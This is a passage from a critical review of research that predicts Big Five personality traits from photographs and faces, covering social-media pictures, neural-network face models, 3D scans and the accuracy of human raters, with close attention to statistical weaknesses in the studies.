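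Accuracy was 55–56% with the sample split in the middle and 60–62% with a quartile split. The researchers conclude from the difference that pictures of people near the mean are harder to recognise. That is true, but any weak correlation between pictures and personality would produce the same pattern. The first range corresponds to a correlation of 0.16 to 0.19 and the second to about 0.20 to 0.24, so both results indicate a correlation of about 0.2, which explains around 4% of the variance.

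| Family of features | Number | Accuracy alone, quartile split |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic features | 82 | 52–55% |
| Visual words in a grid | 960 | 54% |
| Network features | 4,096 | 59–61% |
| File bytes and format | 280 | 53–55% |
| All four together | 5,418 | 60–62% |

Almost all of the accuracy comes from the network features. Adding the aesthetic features raised accuracy by one point for openness and did not raise it for the other traits. Unlike the aesthetic features, the network features are hard to interpret. They might reflect clothes, rooms, pets or the presence of other people.

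The file bytes did about as well as the aesthetic features. Byte counts depend partly on how much detail a picture contains, and the format details depend on the software that saved it. A classifier can apparently use this information to score a few points above chance without representing a face. In any study of pictures that people supply themselves, a model may therefore pick up differences between cameras or editing programs as well as differences between people.

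### How far to trust the 60%

Sampling error matters much less here than in the 2014 study. A quartile split leaves about 6,500 pictures, so each test set has about 1,600. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, which puts 60% accuracy eight standard errors above chance.

A bigger worry is that Segalin and colleagues do not say whether they selected the features using only the training pictures. If they used all the pictures, the test was not fully held out. Some useless features would have been selected because they happened to correlate with the trait across the whole collection, including the test pictures, which would have inflated the classifier's accuracy on the test.

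The size of this effect depends on how strict the selection was. The researchers say they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 82 features and 6,500 people, a correlation would need to reach about 0.04 to be significant. Yet their table marks correlations of 0.02 as significant, which is close to the cut-off without correction.

An uncorrected test would select about 205 of the 4,096 network features by chance. For extraversion, Segalin and colleagues kept 248 or 284 (the paper contains both figures). By a rough calculation, 205 useless features that were unrelated to one another could produce a test accuracy a little above 60% if the researchers had selected them using all the pictures.

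The real features overlap a great deal, which would make the effect smaller. The effect was also probably not overwhelming, since 172 visual words passed the selection for extraversion and still reached only 54%. Kachur and colleagues obtained an average correlation of 0.24 on held-out people, though with photographs taken according to instructions. A correlation near 0.2 is therefore believable for Facebook profile pictures, but it may be somewhat too high.

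The paper's count of significant correlations is less trustworthy. The paper lists about half of the network features as significant for every trait, with an average correlation of 0.012, but in a sample of 11,736 people, a correlation below 0.018 isn't significant even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Segalin and colleagues also compared their model with 23 human raters, on a subset of 150 pictures.

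### Posted and liked pictures

An Instagram account may hold hundreds of pictures. Averaging a feature over many pictures reduces the effect of chance differences between them, so the feature could be more strongly linked to personality than it is in a single profile picture. However, studies of these collections include far fewer people than studies of profile pictures.

Ferwerda and colleagues studied the Instagram accounts of 113 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire. They were interested in how people alter their pictures with filters, and predicted personality from colour statistics and the presence of faces and people. Segalin and colleagues report that the study used about 200 pictures per person and that its root mean square prediction error ranged from 0.66 for conscientiousness to 0.95 for neuroticism.

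Branz and colleagues ran a similar study with 179 students in Nuremberg and about 16,000 pictures. A Google program labelled the objects in each picture, and the researchers sorted the labels into 29 categories, such as sports, architecture and clothing. Their prediction errors, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 0.55 for agreeableness to 0.79 for neuroticism, lower than those Ferwerda and Tkalčič later reported in an Instagram study. Branz and colleagues do not report the baseline error from guessing the average score for everyone, which makes their results hard to interpret. That baseline is lower when the volunteers have similar scores, so a lower error may reflect a better model or a more uniform sample.

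Their correlations are more informative, especially for openness. They tested 44 features against five traits. About 18 of the 44 correlations with openness were significant at the 5% level, compared with two expected by chance. For the other four traits together, about 13 of 176 were significant, compared with nine expected by chance. The features overlap (the share of warm pixels is the complement of the share of cold ones), so the 18 significant results amount to far fewer independent findings. Still, the students' pictures seem to contain some information about openness and not much about the other traits.

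Samani and colleagues directly compared the profile, posted and liked pictures of 300 Flickr users. The users had questionnaire scores and came from a collection built around favourite pictures. The researchers downloaded each user's profile picture and up to 300 posted and 300 liked pictures. They extracted colours, neural network features, the network's predictions of objects and scenes, and tags from a commercial labelling program, then averaged these over each user's pictures.

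Posted pictures predicted personality best overall, and did especially well for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Profile pictures were the best predictor of conscientiousness and the worst predictor of agreeableness. The researchers found the profile pictures "surprisingly effective", given that each user had only one.

Repeating the analysis 100 times with different random splits barely changed the results. This shows that how the users were divided did not matter, but a different sample of 300 users might still give different results. With 300 people, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.31, so small differences between kinds of picture could easily be due to chance.

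A second collection covered 334 people with accounts on both Flickr and Twitter. Combining posted, liked and profile pictures always improved the predictions, and combining the two platforms improved them slightly further for every trait except extraversion. Skowron, Tkalčič and colleagues had earlier reported smaller errors when they combined Twitter and Instagram data from 62 users. But Samani and colleagues again used a language model to estimate people's traits from their tweets, so part of the improvement may come from better predicting the model's estimates rather than personality itself.

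They checked this by training models on the tweet-based scores and testing them on the Flickr users' questionnaire scores. These models did as well as models trained on questionnaires, which is useful evidence that tweet-based labels contain some information about self-reported traits. The evidence is imprecise because a quartile split leaves only about 150 of the 300 users, giving each accuracy figure a standard error of about four percentage points.

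### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have used newer networks, but their tests are weaker than the 2017 test. Ashawa, Bryan and Owoh (2025), in *Personality Prediction Model*, recruited 941 Instagram users to answer a 44-item questionnaire. One network described the setting of each picture and another counted the people in it. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, combined these results with account details such as the number of followers.

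The average error ranged from 0.08 for agreeableness to 0.12 for conscientiousness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers give no correlations, and they report that the predictions cluster around one value for each trait, such as 0.6 for extraversion. They find it somewhat encouraging that these values match the averages in a larger population, but a model that always predicted the average would match them too.

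Ashawa and colleagues also seem to have tested their model on only eight people. The standard error of an average is usually the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For extraversion, they report a standard deviation of 0.1155 and a standard error of 0.0408. The ratio is 2.83, the square root of 8, and it is the same for the other four traits. This inference assumes that they calculated the standard errors in the usual way.

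*Image and metadata-driven personality inference for career recommendation* (2026) proposes using high-school students' Instagram accounts to suggest careers to them in the United Arab Emirates. *From Selfies to Futures*, a post about the same project, reports 97% accuracy in a pilot with 30 accounts. If the students were divided at the median, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of more than 0.99. With a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.7, even a perfect measure of the trait would be right only about 82% of the time. The reported accuracy is therefore due more to the small size of the pilot than to what the pictures reveal about personality.

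General-purpose models that accept both images and text can now process a whole album at once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, using ten pictures from each of 251 volunteers. However, they predicted Myers-Briggs types rather than the Big Five, and they had asked the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their attributes.

### Which associations repeat

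The most consistent finding about extraversion is that extraverts' pictures contain more people. Celli and colleagues found this in 2014, and it appears in both large collections, though the correlations with the number of faces or the presence of several faces are only 0.06 to 0.10. The evidence that extraverts smile more in their pictures is a little weaker. Smiling was associated with extraversion among the 2014 volunteers and in an earlier study of spontaneous photographs that *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?* describes. On Twitter, smiling's correlation with extraversion was just 0.05, well below its correlations with conscientiousness and agreeableness.

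The pattern for openness is equally consistent but in the opposite direction. Open people's profile pictures had fewer faces on both Facebook and Twitter. Branz and colleagues found that open-minded students on Instagram preferred art-related subjects to social scenes, which matched an earlier finding by Ferwerda and Tkalčič.

The link between warm colours and extraversion is more doubtful. Red, pink and yellow were all associated with extraversion on Facebook, but Segalin and colleagues point out that faces might account for this, since skin is warm in colour and extraverts' pictures contain more of it. Branz and colleagues say their work agrees with earlier studies that extraverts prefer warm colours, but in their data the correlation between extraversion and the share of warm pixels was 0.01.

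Other results about colour contradict each other. In *Using computer vision techniques on Instagram to link users' personalities and genders*, Kim and Kim (2018) surveyed 179 university students and found that the conscientious ones preferred red. Branz and colleagues used very similar methods with the same number of students and found that the conscientious ones preferred blue. Red correlated with openness at 0.24 in the German sample but at −0.03 on Facebook.

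At least one of the contradictions may come from how colourfulness was defined. On Twitter, colourfulness went with higher extraversion (0.04) and lower neuroticism (−0.04). On Facebook both signs were reversed, and Segalin and colleagues conclude that neurotic people post pictures with many colours. But the only feature in their list that fits the name "colourfulness" is the distance between the picture's colours and a perfectly even mixture of all colours, which is large when a few colours dominate. If they used this feature, their result agrees with the Twitter study and, contrary to their conclusion, links neuroticism to pictures dominated by a few colours.

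The platform may also change what a choice of picture means. Paxton-Fear, Hodges and Buckley (2018), in *A picture tells a thousand words*, found that less extraverted people were more likely to show themselves in their Twitter picture. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite on the same network, using personality scores based on tweets. The easiest trait to predict also varied between studies. It was extraversion on Facebook and conscientiousness on Twitter, but extraversion was the hardest to predict for Samani and colleagues' users of both Twitter and Flickr.

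Small samples explain many of these conflicts. A study needs about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07, which is about the size of the best single clues on Facebook. With 179 people, only correlations of about 0.15 or more are significant. If the true correlations are much weaker than that, the significant ones will mostly be overestimates, and some will have the wrong sign.

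## Predicting from the face alone

Several teams have left out the scene altogether to test whether the face alone predicts questionnaire scores.

The simplest test uses a single measurement. Earlier studies had linked the width-to-height ratio of the face to aggression, dominance and risk-taking. Kosinski (2017), in *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies*, compared the ratio with the Big Five scores of 1,692 people who had answered a 100-item questionnaire. Two assistants who did not know the hypothesis measured the faces, as did the Face++ program. The two sets of ratios correlated at 0.86, so poor measurement is unlikely to explain why the ratio did not predict self-reported tendencies.

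Kachur and colleagues expected personality to show in the whole face rather than in isolated features, and trained neural networks to look for it.

### Collecting and screening the photographs

The researchers recruited Russian-speaking volunteers aged 18 to 60 through advertisements on social networks. They asked for several well-lit photographs of the volunteer's face, with a neutral expression, no make-up and nobody else in the picture. 25,202 people completed the questionnaire and uploaded 77,346 images.

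The researchers first screened the questionnaires, dropping 3,035 incomplete ones and another 1,745 from people who had given the same answer throughout or more than ten times in a row. To find people who had clicked at random, they trained a logistic regression to tell real answer sheets from randomly generated ones, using measures of consistency such as the agreement between the two halves of the questionnaire. This removed another 1,618 people and left 18,804.

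Software then removed images with no face or several faces, and a network trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs removed pictures of famous people. The researchers removed partly covered and obviously retouched faces by hand. They also excluded images in which the head was turned or tilted sideways by more than 30 degrees, or raised or lowered by more than 15. A Microsoft program rated how neutral each expression was on a scale from 0 to 1, and they excluded images that scored below 0.5.

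Finally, the researchers converted the images to greyscale, aligned them so that the pupils were in the same two places, and cropped them to 224 × 224 pixels. The final collection had 31,367 images of 12,447 people, about 40% of the original images and about half of the original volunteers.

This is much stricter than in the studies of profile pictures, but photographs with the head turned by 25 degrees or a faint smile could still pass. Greyscale conversion removes colour but leaves differences in lighting and sharpness.

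### From a face to 128 numbers, and from these to five traits

Kachur and colleagues used two networks in sequence, the first of which is convolutional. Its basic operation is to lay a small grid of weights, such as 3 × 3, over a patch of pixels of the same size, multiply each pixel's brightness by the corresponding weight and add the products. If the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, the sum is large wherever brightness rises from left to right, much like dx in SIFT.

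The program slides the grid across the whole picture and repeats this with many other grids. The next layer applies its own grids to the results, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training sets all the weights. Kachur and colleagues chose a residual network, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input. This makes networks with many layers easier to train.

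The researchers trained the first network to tell people apart, using about two million face photographs found through search engines. They trained it to turn each photograph into 128 numbers that stay nearly the same for one person and differ between people. The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. For example, if each photograph had only two numbers, photographs at (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.7) would be 0.22 apart, while one at (0.9, 0.4) would be 0.72 from the first. After training, the researchers used a cut-off of 0.40 for the same person, so the first two photographs would count as one person and the third as somebody else.

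Only the second network, a multilayer perceptron, predicts personality. It takes the 128 numbers and outputs five trait scores. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Kachur and colleagues trained this network on 28,230 photographs of 11,202 people.

They trained separate models for men and women. If men and women differ on average in a trait, a model trained on both can do better than chance just by recognising a person's sex and predicting that sex's average.

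### Accuracy on new people

The test set contained 1,224 images of 505 men and 1,913 images of 740 women. The researchers averaged the predictions across each person's images.

| Trait | Men: r (95% interval) | Women: r (95% interval) | Men: consistency across images | Women: consistency across images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.43) | 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) | 85% | 82% |
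| Neuroticism | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 80% | 85% |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.30) | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.30) | 83% | 81% |
| Extraversion | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.33) | 83% | 79% |
| Openness | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.21) | 86% | 88% |

The correlations range from 0.14 to 0.36, with a mean of 0.243, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. The correlation is highest for conscientiousness in both sexes. In men it is 0.36, which explains 13% of the variance and means that the prediction ranks two random men correctly on the trait 62% of the time. For openness in women, the prediction explains 2% of the variance and ranks two random women correctly 54% of the time.

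Kachur and colleagues suggest that extraversion and neuroticism might have been predicted more accurately if the study had not removed emotional expressions, since both traits involve characteristic emotions. They also report that these two traits were significantly easier to predict in women than in men. With 505 men and 740 women, however, the differences are only about 1.4 standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

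The paper also reports that the average size of the error was 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.17 for random predictions. Random prediction is a weak baseline, because guessing the average for everyone gives an error of only about 0.80. By this measure, the network's predictions are worse than ignoring the photograph and guessing the average.

This is because the researchers standardised the predictions, which makes them vary as much as the real scores do. Predictions from a weak predictor should stay much closer to the average. The root mean square error of standardised predictions is √(2(1 − r)). When r is below 0.5, this is larger than 1, the error from guessing the average. Multiplying each standardised prediction by r lowers the error to √(1 − r²). At r = 0.243 that is 0.97, so using the photograph reduces the error by about 3%. For conscientiousness in men,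 the reduction is about 7%.

### Why consistent scores can be wrong

Different photographs of the same person received similar scores. Differences between people accounted for 79% to 88% of the variance in predicted scores, and differences between photographs of the same person accounted for the rest. The share between people would have been much lower if the scores had depended mainly on the lighting or expression in each photograph.

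Consistent scores across photographs of the same person are useful, but the design makes them almost inevitable. The first network is meant to produce nearly the same 128 numbers for every photograph of a person, so the second network's output will usually be nearly the same too, even if its weights are random and the "trait scores" are meaningless. Consistency therefore doesn't show that the scores measure personality.

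Images of the same person may also share more than the face. If someone takes three pictures in a row with the same phone by the same window, the lighting and camera are the same too. Some uploads were video frames, and two frames from one video would be almost identical.

Traits scored more consistently across a person's photographs were not scored more accurately. Openness in women, for example, had the most consistent scores but also the least accurate. Kachur and colleagues also found no link between the number of photographs a person supplied and the size of the error. Averaging more photographs reduces errors that differ from one picture to the next, but most of the error here is the same in every picture of a person.

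### Five scores with much less than five traits' worth of information

The predicted traits correlate with one another differently from the self-reported traits. In women, conscientiousness and neuroticism correlate at −0.51 in the self-reports and −0.77 in the predictions. Neuroticism and openness correlate at 0.15 in the self-reports and 0.51 in the predictions.

Some correlations between traits change sign in the predicted scores. Agreeable people described themselves as slightly more open than others, with a correlation of 0.20 in men and 0.23 in women, but in the predictions the correlations are −0.32 and −0.24. A researcher using the predicted scores would conclude that agreeable people tend to be less open.

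Kachur and colleagues give the full set of correlations between predictions and questionnaires in the supplement to their paper. Their agreeableness prediction correlates more strongly with self-reported conscientiousness (0.27 in men and 0.28 in women) than with self-reported agreeableness (0.21 and 0.24). These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the "agreeableness" score is clearly not specific to agreeableness.

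The conscientiousness prediction, in turn, does much of the work for the other traits:

| Self-reported trait | Men: prediction for that trait | Men: conscientiousness prediction | Women: prediction for that trait | Women: conscientiousness prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
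| Neuroticism | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| Openness | 0.19 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 |

In men, the five separate predictions have an average absolute correlation of 0.23 with their own traits, and the conscientiousness prediction alone averages 0.22 across all five traits. A model with one output, reversed for neuroticism and openness, would have done nearly as well as the model with five. The gap is wider in women, at 0.25 for the five predictions and 0.21 for the single one, mostly because the extraversion prediction contains some information that the conscientiousness prediction lacks.

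The conscientiousness prediction also seems to pick up something besides conscientiousness. Among men, it correlates −0.22 with openness. Conscientious men are a little less open (−0.12), but since the prediction correlates only 0.36 with men's actual conscientiousness, that would account for a correlation of just −0.04 (0.36 × −0.12).

Kachur and colleagues mention two possible reasons why the predicted trait scores correlate with each other more strongly than the questionnaire scores do. One is a biological basis for a general factor of personality, a single dimension underlying all five traits. The other is consistent differences in picture quality.

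The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. If sharpness were the only useful cue in the photographs, and each prediction were sharpness multiplied by a constant, any two predicted traits would correlate at exactly 1 or −1, however weakly the real traits were related. With several cues, the correlations would be less extreme but would still depend on the cues. A cue that goes with slightly higher agreeableness and slightly lower openness would push the two predictions in opposite directions, which would explain the reversed sign. A general factor explains the reversed sign less well, because people high on that factor are supposed to be more agreeable, conscientious and open.

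### The company behind the study and its data

Three of the five researchers, Kachur, Shutilov and Novokshonov, worked for the company that provided the data. The paper lists the firms AIPictor in Moscow and BestFitMe in London among their affiliations. Biometric Update, in *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs*, describes BestFitMe as a Russian-British start-up. Kachur and Shutilov designed the algorithms and trained the networks, and Kachur also took part in the analysis. The other two, Osin and Davydov, worked at Moscow universities and declared no competing interests.

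A commercial interest makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Kachur and Davydov (2019), in *Face Shape and Personality*, published the questionnaire scores and predictions for the 1,245 people in the test set, collected in Russia between 2016 and 2018, so anyone can recalculate the correlations. The photographs are not available because the volunteers had not consented to their publication, and the paper's data statement does not list the trained networks as available either. Outsiders therefore cannot use these data to test whether the predictions change with lighting, head angle or image quality.

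The data set's title also makes a stronger claim than the paper, which says that face shape may not account for all of the predictions. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) includes the study among its examples of revived physiognomy.

### Three-dimensional scans

Researchers can control far more in a laboratory than by giving volunteers instructions. For *Signatures of personality on dense 3D facial images* (2017), Hu, Xiong and colleagues scanned the faces of 405 men and 429 women at Fudan University in Shanghai, most of them in their early twenties. The volunteers took off make-up and glasses, pulled back their hair, sat straight and kept a neutral expression. The researchers discarded scans with an obvious expression, along with all data on skin colour and texture. They represented each face as 32,251 points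 in space, so the analysis used shape alone.

Each point has three coordinates, so each face has almost 97,000 numbers, far too many for an ordinary regression on about 400 people. Hu and colleagues therefore used partial least squares, which reduces the coordinates to a few weighted combinations that vary together with the trait. For each person, they built the model on everyone else of the same sex and then predicted that person's score.

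Three correlations were significant: 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.23 for agreeableness in men, and 0.21 for extraversion in women. None passes a Bonferroni correction for the ten tests (five traits in each sex), which requires a p-value below 0.005, because the lowest was 0.008. The researchers also chose the number of combinations that best predicted the left-out people, then reported the accuracy for those same people, which tends to inflate it.

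A second analysis avoided that choice by always using all 20 of the main ways in which faces vary, which were found without using the personality scores. The three correlations fell to 0.21, 0.11 and 0.11. For men, the correlations for all five traits were now significant, ranging from 0.11 to 0.21. For women, only the correlation for extraversion was significant, and the other four were between −0.06 and 0.02. The correlation for openness in men was 0.14, which casts doubt on Kachur and colleagues' statement that theirs appears to be the first significant prediction of openness.

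In both studies, conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict in men. For women, the correlation was 0.34 in the Russian photographs and −0.06 in the Chinese scans. This gap may be because Hu and colleagues had data from far fewer women, or because the two populations differ. But scans record the shape of a face much more precisely than photographs do, so the gap could also have arisen if some of the Russian result came from something other than shape.

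Even the scans captured facial expression as well as bone structure. When the researchers exaggerated the pattern associated with agreeableness in men, the corners of the mouth rose into what they call a clear "smile". The pattern for conscientiousness had wider eyes and tension around the mouth. The instructions and the manual check had apparently not eliminated small differences in expression.

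Hu and colleagues checked one other possible explanation, age, since both faces and personality change over the years. The patterns from their main analysis were not significantly correlated with age. Kachur and colleagues, whose volunteers covered a much wider range of ages, report no such check.

### Passport-like photographs and students' faces

*Genuine personality recognition from highly constrained face images* (Anselmi, Noceti and colleagues, 2019) used 997 passport-style photographs of people with neutral expressions, their hair back, and no glasses, jewellery or cosmetics. An existing object-recognition network turned each face into 25,088 numbers, and a small second network learned to predict the traits from them. The researchers trained the second network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

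The paper concludes that personality "can be accurately evaluated" from the face, but its results cannot support this. It reports only the mean squared error, which was between 0.54 and 0.77 when the network predicted each trait separately. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error equal to the variance of the scores, which the paper does not report. The error for extraversion, 0.73, is lower than that only if the standard deviation of the extraversion scores is above 0.85 on the five-point scale.

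The researchers also had the network predict each person's sex as an easy comparison task, and its error was 0.27. They did not report how they coded sex. If they used 0 and 1, the network did worse than giving the same answer for all 604 women and 393 men, which would produce an error of 0.24.

The study used one model for both men and women, although their scores differed significantly on every trait except extraversion. Given the sample size and the reported p-values, a program that recognised only a person's sex would have reached a correlation of at least 0.12 on each of the other four traits. In the researchers' heatmaps for neuroticism, the regions that mattered most to the network were the jaw and the brow, which they describe as the regions that differ most between the sexes. Since the women had higher neuroticism scores, the network may simply have been detecting sex.

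The highest published accuracy comes from Xu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of the Big Five Personality Traits Using Static Facial Images*. They paired 13,347 facial images of Chinese college students with self-reported scores, using 10,667 pairs for training and 1,335 each for testing and validation, which add up to ten fewer than the stated total. Their abstract reports accuracy above 70% in general and above 90% for neuroticism and extraversion.

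If these were median splits, 70% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of 0.59 and 90% to 0.95. Random error in the questionnaire would rule out 90% on most scales, so the classes were probably something else. For example, if nine students in ten belonged to one class, always choosing that class would be 90% accurate. Alternatively, some students may have had images in both the training and test sets. The abstract doesn't define the classes or give the number of students.

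The same team soon added other views of the face in *2.5D Facial Personality Prediction Based on Deep Learning* (Xu et al., 2021), saying that frontal images alone lose much of the information about personality. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of more than 90% for two of the traits, which left little room for improvement on them.

| Study | People | Control of the photographs | Result |
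|---|---|---|---|
| Kachur and colleagues | 12,447 Russian-speaking adults | Own photographs taken to instructions, then screened | r = 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Hu and colleagues, second analysis | 834 Han Chinese volunteers | Laboratory scans, shape only | r = 0.11 to 0.21 in men, −0.06 to 0.11 in women |
| Anselmi and colleagues | 997 images | Neutral, passport-like | Squared error of 0.54 to 0.77, with no baseline |
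| Xu and colleagues | Chinese college students, 13,347 pairs | Frontal images | Over 70% accuracy, classes undefined |

### No replication in 2025 or 2026

No independent team appears to have replicated Kachur and colleagues' study in 2025 or 2026 by training a network on face photographs with self-reported Big Five scores and testing it on new people. The closest recent studies differ in the images they use or in what they predict. *Pose as a Modality* (2025) predicts self-reported traits, but from full-body interview videos of 287 people, and combines the face with posture, voice and words. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) uses facial images to predict the impressions people make on others, and warns against using the results for high-stakes decisions.

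In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used the 2020 method to compute trait scores from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, reports that the model had been validated on other large data sets, but the graduates had not taken a personality test.

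## How models compare with human raters

Kachur and colleagues trained a face network whose predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with questionnaire scores. One way to assess that result is to compare it with how accurately people judge strangers from the same kind of picture. Psychologists measure this accuracy in zero-acquaintance experiments, in which the judges have never met the people they judge. One group of volunteers answers a personality questionnaire and poses for a photograph or supplies one. A second group rates each photograph, and the researchers correlate the ratings with the questionnaire scores.

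### What strangers can tell from a photograph

Penton-Voak, Pound and colleagues (*Personality judgments from natural and composite facial images*, 2006) had ten raters judge 294 photographs of faces. Borkenau, Brecke and colleagues (*Extraversion is accurately perceived after a 50-ms exposure to a face*, 2009) had 24 raters judge 149 photographs in which people chose their own expression. Naumann, Vazire and colleagues (*Personality Judgments Based on Physical Appearance*, 2009) took full-body photographs of 123 people, once in a set pose with a neutral expression and once in whatever pose they liked. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (*What does your selfie say about you?*, 2015) showed eight raters 123 selfies from social media.

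Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) used many more raters in *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces*. They asked 223 Dutch students to judge photographs of 140 women at a German university, all with a neutral expression and the same lighting and white background. Each student rated 20 of the women on all five traits, so about 32 students rated each face. The researchers offered a €50 voucher to the most accurate student because raters in earlier studies might have done badly for lack of effort.

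Kachur and colleagues collected the correlations from the four older studies. The table adds those from the Dutch study and, in the last column, the average over the five traits.

| Study | Photographs | Raters per photograph | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penton-Voak and colleagues | 294 faces | 10 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
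| Borkenau and colleagues | 149 faces | 24 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Naumann and colleagues, set pose | 123 full-body | 6 | 0.39 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Naumann and colleagues, free pose | 123 full-body | 6 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 123 selfies | 8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 140 faces | about 32 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

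In three of the four older studies, people judged extraversion best. Yet the correlations for extraversion range from −0.08 to 0.42, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so wide a range. The 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.34 for Penton-Voak and colleagues' result and −0.24 to 0.09 for the Dutch one. The other four traits are harder to judge, and no two studies found that people could judge the same set of them.

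Some of the variation probably comes from what the pictures show. When Naumann and colleagues let people pose freely, the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.20 for agreeableness and from 0.17 to 0.35 for openness. A free pose adds smiles and posture, and a full-body photograph also shows clothes. The Dutch study removed nearly all of these cues, although hair was still visible.

Naumann and colleagues measured raters' accuracy against a combination of people's self-ratings and ratings by others who knew them. This may be why Jaeger and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.29 for extraversion from that study, while Kachur and colleagues quote 0.39. Combined ratings tend to be more reliable than self-ratings alone, so the higher figures are not directly comparable to a model's correlation with self-reports.

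Facebook profile pictures gave mixed results too. In *What Does Your Profile Picture Say About You?*, Turner and Hunt (2014) showed five men and five women the pictures of 52 young women, each for ten seconds. The raters used ten pairs of adjectives rather than Big Five scales. Their average ratings correlated significantly with the women's self-ratings for only two pairs, insensitive–sensitive (0.58) and quiet–loud (0.32). For shy–outgoing, the pair closest to extraversion, the correlation was 0.16.

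The raters agreed with one another much more than with the women's self-ratings. On shy–outgoing, two raters' scores correlated at about 0.43. Women whom the raters found attractive also received higher ratings on traits including calmness, confidence and friendliness. The two adjective pairs on which the raters matched the self-ratings were also the only two unrelated to attractiveness for both male and female raters. Turner and Hunt suggest that people judge less accurately because they give looks too much weight. With 52 women, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the raters may have picked up weaker signals that the study could not detect.

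### One rater or the average of many

Researchers usually average the human ratings of each photograph before correlating them with questionnaire scores. The resulting correlation measures the accuracy of a panel of strangers, which can be considerably higher than that of a typical member.

Suppose that every rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between one rater and the questionnaire, and *a* the correlation between two raters. The average of *k* raters then has a variance of (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*)/*k*. This is less than 1, because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. The covariance of the average with the questionnaire is still *r*, so its correlation is

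*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*))

If ten strangers' ratings each have an accuracy correlation of 0.13 and correlate with one another at 0.2, the average of their ratings has an accuracy correlation of about 0.25. By this measure, a model with a correlation of 0.24 would be nearly twice as accurate as one stranger but no more accurate than the average of ten.

The same reasoning gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

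*ka* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*)

In the Dutch study, two raters' judgements of extraversion correlated at 0.16 to 0.25, depending on the set of faces. The average of 32 raters therefore has a reliability of roughly 0.86 to 0.91. The raters shared an impression of who looked extraverted, and noisy ratings can't explain why it was unrelated to the women's answers on the questionnaire.

In *Recognising faces but not traits*, Satchell, Davis and colleagues (2019) asked 792 people to judge personality from 50 photographs chosen by the people in them, and measured each rater's accuracy with a separate correlation. The correlations averaged 0.18 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for openness, 0.05 for both extraversion and neuroticism, and −0.03 for agreeableness. Many of the raters had an exceptional memory for faces, but they judged personality no better than the others.

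Age may explain part of the result for conscientiousness. Older people among the 50 photographed described themselves as more conscientious (*r* = 0.44), so a rater could be fairly accurate by giving higher scores to people who looked older. When Satchell and colleagues controlled for age and sex, the average correlation fell from 0.18 to −0.11 for conscientiousness and from 0.14 to −0.13 for openness. They conclude that raters had relied on visible age and sex.

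The reversal looks like a scoring error. All five averages changed sign, and the raters who were most accurate before the adjustment became the least accurate after it, with correlations of −0.86 or stronger between the two sets of accuracy scores. Adjusting for two characteristics of the photographed people should leave raters in much the same order. The rating scales ran from "organised" to "disorganised" and from "creative" to "not creative", so the second analysis may have used the ratings without reversing them. If so, the adjusted correlations would be 0.11 for conscientiousness and 0.13 for openness, and age would account for some of the accuracy on conscientiousness and hardly any on openness.

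The 792 raters make the averages precise for these 50 faces, but 50 people is a small sample, and another 50 could give quite different averages.

### Why composite faces give larger figures

Some experiments ask raters to judge composites instead of photographs of individuals. The researcher blends the faces of the people who scored highest on a trait into one image and the faces of the lowest scorers into another. Penton-Voak and colleagues used such composites in their second study. The correlations that Kachur and colleagues list for that study average 0.45, compared with 0.13 for the individual photographs in the first study.

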